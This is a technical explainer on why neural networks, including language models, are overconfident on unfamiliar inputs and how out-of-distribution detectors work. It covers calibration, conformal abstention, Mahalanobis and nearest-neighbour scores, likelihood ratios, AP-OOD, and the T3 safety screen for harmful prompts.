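The matrix V and the vector a are fixed within a region. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, meaning that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Beyond some distance, the point must therefore stay in a single region, where the logits of two labels k and j differ by

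f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

Here v_k is the row of V for label k. Unless (v_k − v_j)·x is zero, the difference grows without limit as α grows, and the softmax probability of one label approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction if no two rows of V are identical.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, does not prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because confidence still becomes high a little further from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not solve the problem either, because the predictions on these inputs have high confidence.

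In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) extended the analysis to inputs in which only one feature becomes extreme, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. Under mild conditions, the network's probabilities stop changing as that feature grows. Standard uncertainty measures therefore settle at a fixed level, whereas a good detector's score should keep rising with distance from the training data.

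Experiments support the theory. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) followed 100 paths outwards from unfamiliar examples. Even models with low confidence at the start of a path reached maximal confidence far along it. The two exceptions used methods designed to keep confidence low on unfamiliar data, and only one of those methods offers a guarantee.

High confidence far from the training data comes from the network's architecture, not from probabilities as such. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples. Far from the data, every closeness score approaches zero, so the labels get nearly equal probabilities. For ordinary networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training set and teaching the network to be unsure about them. This reduced confidence on noise and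 on some unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that a similar method, which uses real images from other collections, lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar objects in a changed style.

### How much of this applies to language models

The theorem does not apply directly to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their inputs are bounded. The model turns each token into one of a fixed set of vectors, so a user can type unusual words but cannot scale up the input without limit. Hein and colleagues note the same limit for images, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness.

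Transformers are also not piecewise linear, partly because they use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer normalization step keeps a network's average output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the training data. The main proof assumes an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence with a squared-error loss, though they extend it to other architectures under certain conditions. In their experiments, the outputs of small networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of networks with it quickly levelled off.

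A network with bounded outputs can still be very confident. Even if the difference between two logits can never exceed 10, the softmax can give one option a probability of 99.995%. A network that is confident at the edge of its training data might stay about as confident beyond it. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark of medical data, includes a toy example with two-dimensional inputs. Two conventional networks became more confident as inputs moved away from the data. A transformer became more confident in some directions and less confident in others, so it had the same problem to a lesser degree.

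Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) dispute this picture in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. Softmax confidence has modest success at detecting unfamiliar input, which would be impossible if networks were always confident on it. They attribute this success to where trained networks place the boundaries between labels and to how deep layers filter their input, and they consider low-dimensional intuitions misleading. In their tests, overlap caused more of the failures than extrapolation did. Overlap occurs when the final layer represents an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one, so the network treats it as familiar.

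This seems to better describe how language models fail. A question about an invented species differs from one about a real species only in the name. It may resemble the training text in every respect the model represents, in which case the model continues it as it would a question about a real species. Pearce and colleagues found that pre-training reduces overlap, which may partly explain why newer models handle invented names better.

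### Calibration is an average

Good calibration in testing might seem to rule these problems out. It does not, because calibration averages over all the test cases. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. Familiar questions make up 90% of the test, and it gets 80% of those right. The other 10% are unfamiliar, and it gets only 30% of those right. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

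An evaluator who compares the model's stated confidence of 80% with its overall accuracy of 75% would see slight overconfidence, but the gap on the unfamiliar questions is 50 points. Lowering the stated confidence to 75% matches it to overall accuracy but leaves a 45-point gap on the unfamiliar questions and makes the model underconfident on the familiar ones. If the model had answered 85.6% of the familiar questions correctly, its overall accuracy would have been 80%, and it would have appeared perfectly calibrated without any adjustment, even though the 50-point gap on the unfamiliar questions remained.

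Average accuracy also depends on the share of questions that are unfamiliar. If half are unfamiliar once the system is in use, the original model's accuracy falls to 55% while its stated confidence stays at 80%. A confidence threshold can't separate the familiar questions from the unfamiliar ones, because both get the same score.

Saeed and colleagues measured calibration separately for each type of input. They fine-tuned the two Qwen models on four tasks, including news topics and school science questions, and used held-out questions from the same tasks to correct the confidence scale. They then computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

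| | 0.6B model: accuracy | 0.6B model: calibration error | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four familiar tasks | 78.5% | 0.018 | 91.4% | 0.038 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 4 options) | 46.5% | 0.095 | 71.3% | 0.077 |
| Twitter finance topics (20 options) | 38.2% | 0.114 | 59.5% | 0.167 |
| Banking requests (77 options) | 19.2% | 0.108 | 56.3% | 0.128 |

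The calibration error on the new tasks is between two and six times as large as on the familiar ones. Long lists of options may explain part of this on the finance and banking tasks, but MMLU has only four options, as do some of the familiar tasks. "Familiar" here refers to the fine-tuning data, since nobody outside Qwen's developer can check what its pre-training data contained. Before fine-tuning, the errors on the banking and finance tasks were much larger, from 0.375 to 0.582, so fine-tuning on four tasks also improved calibration on others. Some shifts did little harm. When only the mix of news topics changed, accuracy was about as high as on the familiar tasks or higher.

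### Conformal guarantees and abstention under shift

Conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee, while calibration is only a measurement. Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants lists of options that contain the right one at least 90% of the time. For each question, the developer computes a score equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means the model considered that option unlikely. The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new question, the system scores every option the same way and lists those at or below the cut-off.

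The guarantee comes from ranking the new question's score among those of the other 99. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable, then the score of the new question's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This argument requires exchangeability but not an accurate or calibrated model, since a poor model just produces longer lists. If new questions come from an unfamiliar source on which the model tends to give the right answer a low probability, the right answers' scores will tend to rank near 100, and the lists can include the right answer far less than 90% of the time.

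In recent work on abstention, Saeed and colleagues tried to preserve some of this protection when the source changes by replacing the maximum probability with a learned risk score. The score combines the entropy, the highest probability, the gap between the top two options and the number of options. They trained it to predict errors using data from the familiar tasks and two others. A procedure called Learn-then-Test then chooses the threshold by testing candidates from strictest to most permissive on data not used for the risk score. A threshold passes if a statistical upper bound on the error rate among answered questions is below the target, and the procedure stops at the first failure. With 90% probability, the error rate stays within the target on new data that are exchangeable with the data used to test the thresholds.

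The evaluation tested each rule on nine shifted sets of questions with three training runs each (27 tests) and set a target of at most 10% errors. In this comparison, the conformal system answered only when its list contained a single option. The full system adds signals to the risk score, such as whether the answer changes when the options are reordered. It also applies a stricter threshold to inputs that look unfamiliar.

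| Rule | 0.6B model: answered / wrong | 0.6B model: tests above target | 4B model: answered / wrong | 4B model: tests above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal lists | 53.6% / 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% / 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Maximum probability, tested threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% / 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, tested threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% / 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
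| Full system | 33.3% / 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% / 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to conformal prediction, which controls how often its list of options contains the right one, not how often a single-option answer is wrong. The learned score clearly helped the smaller model, though some of the improvement in safety came from answering less often. Treating unfamiliar-looking inputs separately changed little. Distance from the familiar data alone predicted errors at or barely above chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

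These figures cover only nine shifts, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen. The full system never exceeded a target of 5%, but only because it answered almost nothing on shifted input. Some errors also cannot be filtered out by any threshold on these scores. On the banking and finance tasks, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

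The system has two fallbacks. It can monitor its stream of inputs and switch to a stricter threshold when an alarm detects a change. Among streams that changed to MMLU questions, this reduced the share with error rates above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. The system can also collect labeled examples from the new source, retrain on them and choose a new threshold. This worked for the customer requests with a "none of the above" option, where the two models answered 45% and 67% of questions with at most 4.5% errors. For the banking requests, the system still withheld every answer. The second fallback restores the guarantee by making the new source familiar, so it cannot protect the first users who ask unfamiliar questions.

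### Uncertain about the label or outside the data

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a different use of confidence scores, which is to detect unfamiliar input directly. Li and colleagues tested both ways that confusing label uncertainty with out-of-distribution uncertainty could cause errors.

Familiar inputs can produce low confidence. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and many of its pictures show objects from more than one category. Low confidence in any one label is reasonable for such a picture, even though it comes from the training distribution. Confidence scores separated these pictures from photographs of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

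Networks can be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labeled dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as it gave real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on pictures of striped patterns as on familiar photographs, so using confidence to detect the patterns was close to guessing.

To measure this second kind of error more broadly, Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar examples and measured the share of unfamiliar examples it also accepts. A perfect detector would accept none, and a random score would accept 95%. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% on average. The largest logit and the energy score, −ln Σ_j exp(z_j), keep the information about overall size that the softmax discards, but they still accepted more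 than 60%. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, accepted between 45% and 56% of the hardest set.

In their language example, Li and colleagues use a version of BART, an older language model, trained on the MultiNLI dataset. Each item pairs two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right on 96% of familiar test items. Li and colleagues then applied the same threshold to two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. Depending on the score, the threshold accepted 95% to 96% of SNLI examples, no better than a random score. For QNLI, their results table gives 83% to 88%, although they report more than 92% in the text.

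Whether these are failures depends partly on whether the model's answers were wrong, and Li and colleagues report no accuracy on either dataset. SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, but its sentences come from image captions. The model may have answered many items correctly despite this covariate shift. If so, its high confidence was appropriate, as it may have been for the newspaper program that labeled words in weblogs. Such confidence would not mislead a user who wants to know which answers to trust, but it would give no warning that the source has changed to a user who needs one.

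QNLI is a more likely case of misplaced confidence. It pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A sentence can't imply or contradict a question, so MultiNLI's labels fit poorly. If the model gave confident labels to most of these pairs, much of that confidence was probably unwarranted. The scores detected QNLI somewhat better than SNLI, as we would expect if confidence depends more on whether the task makes sense than on where the text comes from. Two datasets are too few to establish this.

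### Does epistemic uncertainty close the gap?

A natural reply is that these tests used the wrong kind of uncertainty. Ambiguous photographs involve aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and which more training would not remove. An OOD detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. To separate the two, we consider many models that all fit the training data, with parameters Θ that vary from one model to the next:

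H(E[p(y | x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y | x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

H is entropy and E is now an average over the models. The left side is the entropy of their averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of each model's own prediction and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, measures how much the models disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

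Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two possible answers. If both models give each answer 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model gives the first answer 99% and the other gives it 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50% for each answer, so the total is again 0.69 nats. But each model's own entropy is only 0.06 nats, and the remaining 0.64 nats (after rounding) are epistemic. The question about Cambridge should resemble the first case. An unfamiliar input should resemble the second, because the training loss does not constrain predictions on such inputs, so models that agree on the training data can disagree on them. This lack of constraint undermines a single model's confidence, but it also makes disagreement between models informative.

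Li and colleagues reply that as familiar data accumulate, epistemic uncertainty shrinks for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. With unlimited training data, only one setting of the parameters remains plausible, so the models all make the same prediction, even for an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an input is familiar. When they enlarged the training set of a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the range of plausible parameters narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened towards the level of a single model.

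The demonstration used a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and enough familiar data can determine every parameter of such a layer. Large networks are more flexible. Ziomek and colleagues showed that networks that fit the training data equally well can differ without limit on other inputs, and they could still disagree after training on more data of the same kind. The objection therefore doesn't show that every model's epistemic uncertainty must vanish on unfamiliar input.

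It is less certain that practical methods capture that disagreement. The usual approach is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points. Because the networks share an architecture and a training method, they may extrapolate in the same way and agree even where the data don't justify it. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under their conditions, the uncertainty of ReLU ensembles also settles at a fixed level far from the data.

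Another part of Li and colleagues' objection applies even with perfect estimates, because epistemic uncertainty still concerns the choice of label. If every plausible classifier of cats and dogs relies on ear shape, and part of the aeroplane looks like a pointed ear, they will all agree on "cat". Conversely, a rare breed of dog belongs to the training distribution, but the classifiers may disagree about it because they were trained on few examples.

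Training several large language models from scratch is very expensive, so most confidence scores use one model with one set of parameters. The mutual information term is then zero, and the formula counts all the variation among sampled answers as aleatoric, including any that comes from missing knowledge. Semantic entropy is high both when a question is ambiguous and when the answer is a name the model never learned. Ulmer and Cinà cite a 2021 result by Mukhoti and colleagues that a single network's output distribution is not enough to separate these cases.

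## How an out-of-distribution detector works

An OOD detector compares the input with examples of familiar text, so it can classify the question about Cambridge as familiar even though the model's answers to it vary.

### From reference data to a threshold

To build a detector, the developer chooses reference data, represents each text as a vector, fits a description of those vectors, scores new inputs against that description, and sets a threshold beyond which the system treats an input as OOD.

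The reference data determine what counts as familiar. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that summarizes news, using 100,000 articles from its fine-tuning data as the reference set. Choosing reference data is harder for a general-purpose chatbot. Even if its training data are public, each phase of its training uses different data, and it is unclear which phase should define what is familiar.

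The developer can represent a text as a vector by taking the model's hidden state at the last token, averaging the hidden states over all tokens, or using a separate network that places texts with similar meanings close together. Lang and colleagues write the detector as d(g(x)), where g turns the text x into a vector and d turns the vector into a score. The choice of g greatly affects how well the detector works. In one comparison they cite, pre-trained transformers gave the best detection, while older representations often did worse than chance.

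The detector can represent the reference set by a few summary statistics or by the stored vectors. Ideally, its score would rank inputs by their probability under the reference distribution, but the score doesn't have to be a probability.

A developer can set the threshold using only familiar texts, by scoring a held-out set and finding the value that 95% of them stay within. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of familiar inputs, if future ones come from the same source. Nobody can know in advance what share of unfamiliar inputs it will miss, because that depends on which ones arrive. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, chose a stricter threshold that accepts 80% of familiar data, reasoning that even carefully made datasets contain outliers.

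### Distance from the mean

The simplest description of the reference set consists of its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new vector z is

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and a mean of (0, 0). Their variance is 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

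(2, 0): 2²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 1

(0, 2): 0²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 16

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution, 95% of them have a squared distance below 5.99, so a threshold at that value accepts the first point and flags the second.

This scaling makes a large difference on real text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance from the mean of the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944.

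Estimating the covariance matrix requires a lot of data, however, because it has 524,800 distinct entries for vectors with 1,024 dimensions. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested detectors on Meta's LLaMA 7B after fine-tuning it to sort texts into categories. With one reference example per category, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.5, because spread can't be estimated from a single example. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors and needs no covariance, scored between 0.905 and 0.991 with the same examples. With the full reference sets, the two measures performed about equally well.

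### Several clusters and the nearest neighbour

Mahalanobis distance suits reference vectors that form a single cloud around their mean. But text collections usually cover several topics, tasks or languages, and each tends to form its own cluster. Suppose half of a bank's customer requests concern transfers and have vectors around (−3, 0), while the other half concern lost cards and have vectors around (3, 0). Within each cluster, the variance is 0.25 in each direction. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are almost no requests. A new input at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so the detector rates it as more familiar than any real request.

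If the reference texts have category labels, the developer can give each category its own mean μ_c and use the distance to the nearest one:

d²(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance within the categories. The input at (0, 0) now scores 3²/0.25 = 36. This approach suits text classifiers, but Darrin and colleagues point out that text generators have no such categories. They also report that the single-cluster assumption is false for text generation.

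Nearest-neighbour methods need neither labels nor an assumption about the shape of the data. They store all the reference vectors and use the distance to the k-th closest one, written z₍ₖ₎:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In the banking example, an input at (0, 0) is far from every stored request, so it gets a high score. The number k is usually larger than one so that a single odd reference text cannot give nearby inputs a low score. The system must store and search the whole reference set, and ordinary distance gives every direction the same weight. These disadvantages can outweigh the advantage with clusters. On Hofmann and colleagues' news summarizer, for example, the nearest-neighbour score did worse than Mahalanobis distance with a single mean.

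Darrin and colleagues search for the nearest neighbour among output probabilities instead of hidden states. As the model writes its output, they average its next-token distributions into one distribution p̄(x), and compare it with the averages R from reference inputs:

a(x) = min over p in R of D(p ‖ p̄(x))

D measures how different two probability distributions are. The nearest reference text determines the score, so a person can look up that text. For example, a Spanish-to-English translation model translated the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria" as "Austràlia is not Austria". The nearest reference text was "La vida no es fácil" (life is not easy), with a score of 0.82. The model copied another Catalan sentence, about working until ten at night, without translating it. The nearest reference text for that sentence was an unrelated Spanish idiom, with a score of 1.23.

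### The ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

A language model can assign a probability to any text, so a model fine-tuned on the reference data might seem to measure familiarity directly. But short texts get higher probabilities than long ones, whatever their content. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, largely remove this effect by dividing by the probability from the base model, the version before fine-tuning:

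S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio S indicates unfamiliar text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on legal documents. A long contract has a log-probability of −300 under the base model and −220 under the fine-tuned one, so ln S = −300 + 220 = −80. A short film review has log-probabilities of −60 and −75, so ln S = −60 + 75 = 15. The fine-tuned model's probability alone would rank the review as more familiar than the contract, but the ratio correctly ranks the contract as more familiar.

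The method is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that if we knew the distributions of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the best possible test would be a threshold on the ratio of an input's probabilities under the two. Nobody knows the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues use the base model as a stand-in, assuming that unfamiliar input will still be ordinary human language.

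Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and Mistral models. With newsgroup posts as familiar text and film reviews as unfamiliar text, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008 using plain probability and 1.000 using the ratio. The newsgroup posts are much longer than the reviews, and 0.008 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, so length alone probably separates the two collections. CLINC150 is a more informative test. It contains short requests to a digital assistant, some of which fall outside the assistant's 150 categories. The ratio raised AUROC on this test from 0.821 to 0.917. A version of Mahalanobis distance that used the category labels reached 0.982, which the researchers attribute to the large number of categories.

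The ratio does worse when unfamiliar input isn't ordinary language. With normal text messages as the reference data, plain probability detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960, while the ratio scored 0.866. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters. The base model also assigns these misspellings low probability, so dividing by its probability removes some of the evidence.

Short questions are also difficult. Zhang and colleagues gave general questions to MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. On two of three sets of general questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.21 or less, well below chance. They then let the fine-tuned model answer and computed the ratio for the answer, expecting unfamiliar questions to produce strange answers. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states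 that have them and answered 30. The ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC above 0.5 in all these tests, which covered mathematics, law and medicine, but it reached only 0.61 and 0.64 on the two general sets where the ratio for the question had fallen below chance. With this version, the judgment of the input also depends on the model's answer.

The same subtraction works with vectors. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background collection from the distance to the reference data.

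### Training on outside examples

If a developer has examples of unfamiliar text, the most direct approach is to train a binary classifier to separate them from the reference data. A simple version computes

p(in | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of −ln p(in | z) over familiar texts and −ln(1 − p(in | z)) over outside ones. If the classifier is flexible enough and has enough data, its logit approaches

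ln(p_in(z) / p_out(z)) + ln(N_in / N_out)

The last term depends only on the numbers of familiar and outside examples, so the classifier also learns a likelihood ratio. Unlike the fine-tuned/base ratio, this one uses the distribution of the outside examples that the developer collected as p_out. When Zhang and colleagues made a similar change for text messages, replacing the base model with a second model fine-tuned on spam, AUROC rose from 0.866 to 1.000.

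A detector that scores perfectly on held-out spam may still miss other kinds of outside input, just as the classifier that learned "everything else" from cups and skyscrapers failed on hamsters. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the outside examples determine where the boundary lies, so it may be in the wrong place if later inputs are of another kind. Outside examples can also be scarce. For instance, recordings of faulty machines are hard to collect because faults are rare.

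Developers can make artificial examples when they lack real ones. Lang and colleagues describe methods that replace phrases in familiar texts, generate new vectors near the edge of the reference data, or take points on the line between vectors from two categories. The last method would produce the input at (0, 0) in the banking example.

### What averaging token vectors loses

A transformer computes a vector for each token, but most of these scores need one vector for the whole text. The usual solution is to average the token vectors. Hofmann and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show how averaging can lose information. Each familiar text has two tokens, with vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has two with vectors near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All of the averages lie near (0, 0), so no score computed from them can separate the two kinds of text, even though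 their token vectors are in different places.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on a learned vector w:

z̄ = Σ_s a_s z_s, where a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t)

Here z_s is the vector of token s, and β controls how much more weight goes to tokens whose vectors point in the direction of w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products w·z_s in a familiar text are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). In an unfamiliar text, both products are 0, so the weights are equal and the pooled vector is (0, 0), which is now easy to separate from that of the familiar text.

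AP-OOD uses several such vectors, w_1 to w_M, and adds up the squared differences between the new text and the reference data:

d²(Z) = Σ_j (w_j·z̄_j − w_j·μ_j)²

Z stands for all the token vectors of the new text. The vector z̄_j is pooled from them using the weights from w_j, and μ_j is pooled the same way from all the tokens in the reference data. In the example, the squared difference is 0 for a familiar text and about 3.7 for an unfamiliar one.

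This formula generalizes Mahalanobis distance. When β is 0, all tokens get equal weight, and a suitable set of vectors gives exactly the Mahalanobis formula. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, those vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 2), which again give 1 and 16.

AP-OOD learns its vectors by minimizing the average distance of the reference texts minus Σ_j ln ‖w_j‖². Without the second term, shrinking the vectors to zero would make every text's distance zero. The language model's parameters do not change.

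If outside examples are available, the method trains a binary classifier with p(in | Z) = exp(−d²(Z)). The penalty is d² for a familiar text and −ln(1 − exp(−d²)) for an outside text. The outside-text penalty falls from 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.05 at a squared distance of 3, so training increases the distance of outside texts. In the summarization tests, performance improved steadily as the number of outside texts rose to 10,000.

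The main tests used PEGASUS, an older summarization model fine-tuned on BBC articles. The table gives the share of unfamiliar articles that each detector accepted when it used no outside examples and accepted 95% of familiar articles. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map the reference data into a small ball, then measures how far a new input falls from the ball's centre.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news sites | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
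|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the detectors could already recognize Reddit posts and chat dialogues. AP-OOD was better at distinguishing one news publisher from another, a small change of style that averaging mostly hides. It had no more fitted parameters than Mahalanobis distance, so the improvement did not come from a larger detector.

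AP-OOD still accepted 70% of unfamiliar text in English-to-French translation, compared with 77% for perplexity, the best alternative. Hofmann and colleagues also applied AP-OOD to a model of the type used in chatbots, but with only 160 million parameters, so the method's value for large models remains to be shown.

### Unsafe prompts as unfamiliar prompts

An OOD detector can also screen prompts for safety if its reference data contain only safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on known attacks will always lag behind new ones. Their system, Trust the Typical (T3), learns what safe use looks like from about 40,000 ordinary chatbot requests, without any harmful examples, and flags prompts that differ from it.

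Three public text encoders each turn a prompt into a vector, which the system rescales to length 1. For each encoder, the system draws a ball around every reference vector, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It records whether any of these balls contain the new prompt, and how many do. It then draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts, and records whether this ball contains any reference vectors, and what share of them. Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers. A density model fitted to the same 12 numbers for safe prompts scores how unusual they are in combination. Half of the features involve other new prompts, so a prompt's score depends partly on the batch it arrives in.

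The name refers to a feature of spaces with many dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. Ganguly and colleagues found that the vectors of 10,000 safe prompts form a similar hollow shell. A prompt whose vector is close to the mean would therefore be unusual even though the density there is high, and features based on neighbours can detect this.

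They also derive how the features behave with a very large reference set. Nearly all safe prompts then fall inside at least one reference ball. If a share α of harmful prompts lies outside the region that safe prompts occupy, the same share falls outside all the balls. The system can detect the remaining harmful prompts only if their density differs from that of safe prompts.

The results below give the share of safe prompts that each system flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. This reverses the measure in the AP-OOD table, where the fixed 95% referred to familiar texts. PolyGuard is a specialized safety model, and Perspective API is a commercial service that rates the toxicity of comments.

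| Harmful examples | T3 | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 3.5% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% | 95.6% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 87.6% | 72.7% | 84.3% |

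Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval compared with the "best baseline". That baseline is DuoGuard, another safety model, which flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. Perspective API and PolyGuard did better than DuoGuard on this test, and the reduction compared with them is about 26-fold.

A larger problem is that the safe prompts were requests to chatbots, while the harmful examples in the first two rows were tweets. A detector could do well on those rows by recognizing tweets. This could explain why T3 did much worse on BeaverTails, where the harmful examples are questions to a chatbot. T3's AUROC of 0.98 on HILL, a set of attacks that present harmful requests as a student's questions, is some evidence against this explanation, although those questions may also have a recognizable style.

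The results across languages have a similar weakness. With only English reference data, T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. The safe prompts came from the same collection as the reference data, so a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also have done well on the Japanese test.

The method also depends on clean reference data. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's collection of paired chatbot responses, using the preferred responses as the safe set. Many of these contained profanity and were nearly identical to the rejected ones, and every method they tested performed at about chance level.

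T3 is fast enough to run while a model generates text. Checking the output every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time on 500 prompts and 6% on 5,000.

### Three degrees of separateness

T3 does not use the internal states of the model it protects, whereas AP-OOD uses that model's hidden states. Detectors therefore vary in how separate they are from the generating model, as the table shows.

| Detector | Data it needs | What it shares with the generating model |
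|---|---|---|
| A score read from the model's logits | None for the score itself; some familiar texts to set a threshold | All the parameters and the whole computation |
| An estimator fitted to the model's hidden states | Reference texts run through the model, and access to its hidden states | The representation, but not the rule that turns it into a score |
| A network with its own training | Text to train the network, and reference texts for the detector | No parameters; possibly some training text and a similar architecture |

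The maximum softmax probability and the energy score are computed from the logits, which makes them the easiest to add to an existing system, but they share the weaknesses of the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues compared them with distances between the same model's hidden states. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data and no fine-tuning, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B was 0.441 with the maximum probability, 0.571 with the energy score and 0.997 with Mahalanobis distance. The logit-based scores missed information in the hidden states that was almost sufficient to recognize unfamiliar text.

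That comparison puts the logit scores at a disadvantage because, without fine-tuning, the model often failed to name any of the categories. Fine-tuning raised detection performance to 0.959 for maximum probability and 0.968 for the energy score, while Mahalanobis distance stayed almost the same, at 0.995. The gap was also smaller when the unfamiliar texts were banking requests from new categories, which are harder to tell from familiar ones. In that test, maximum probability scored 0.936 and Mahalanobis distance 0.958 after fine-tuning.

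Logit scores can do better than distances computed from hidden states. Darrin and colleagues gave translation models sentences in a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. A score based only on how far the next-token distributions were from uniform had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Mahalanobis distance. For unfamiliar kinds of dialogue, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.84 compared with 0.79. Distances also require access to hidden states, which a provider's interface may not make available.

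Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and AP-OOD are usually fitted to a model's hidden states. They can use information that the logits discard, but they cannot recover a distinction that the model never represented. If the model computes the same hidden states h for two inputs, such as a real species and an invented one, any score s(h) is the same for both. The developer must also refit the estimator whenever the model changes, because the hidden states change with it. Even storing LLaMA 7B's numbers at lower precision, as 8-bit integers, reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.991 to 0.955 on film reviews.

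The likelihood ratio falls between these categories. It needs only output probabilities, but from two models, one of which began as a copy of the other. A binary classifier can use either the generating model's hidden states or its own representation.

The encoders in T3 are trained separately from the generating model. They can work with a closed model that outputs only text, and they may represent a distinction that the generating model does not. They are not fully independent of that model if they learned from much of the same web text, or if the developer builds them from a model in the same family.

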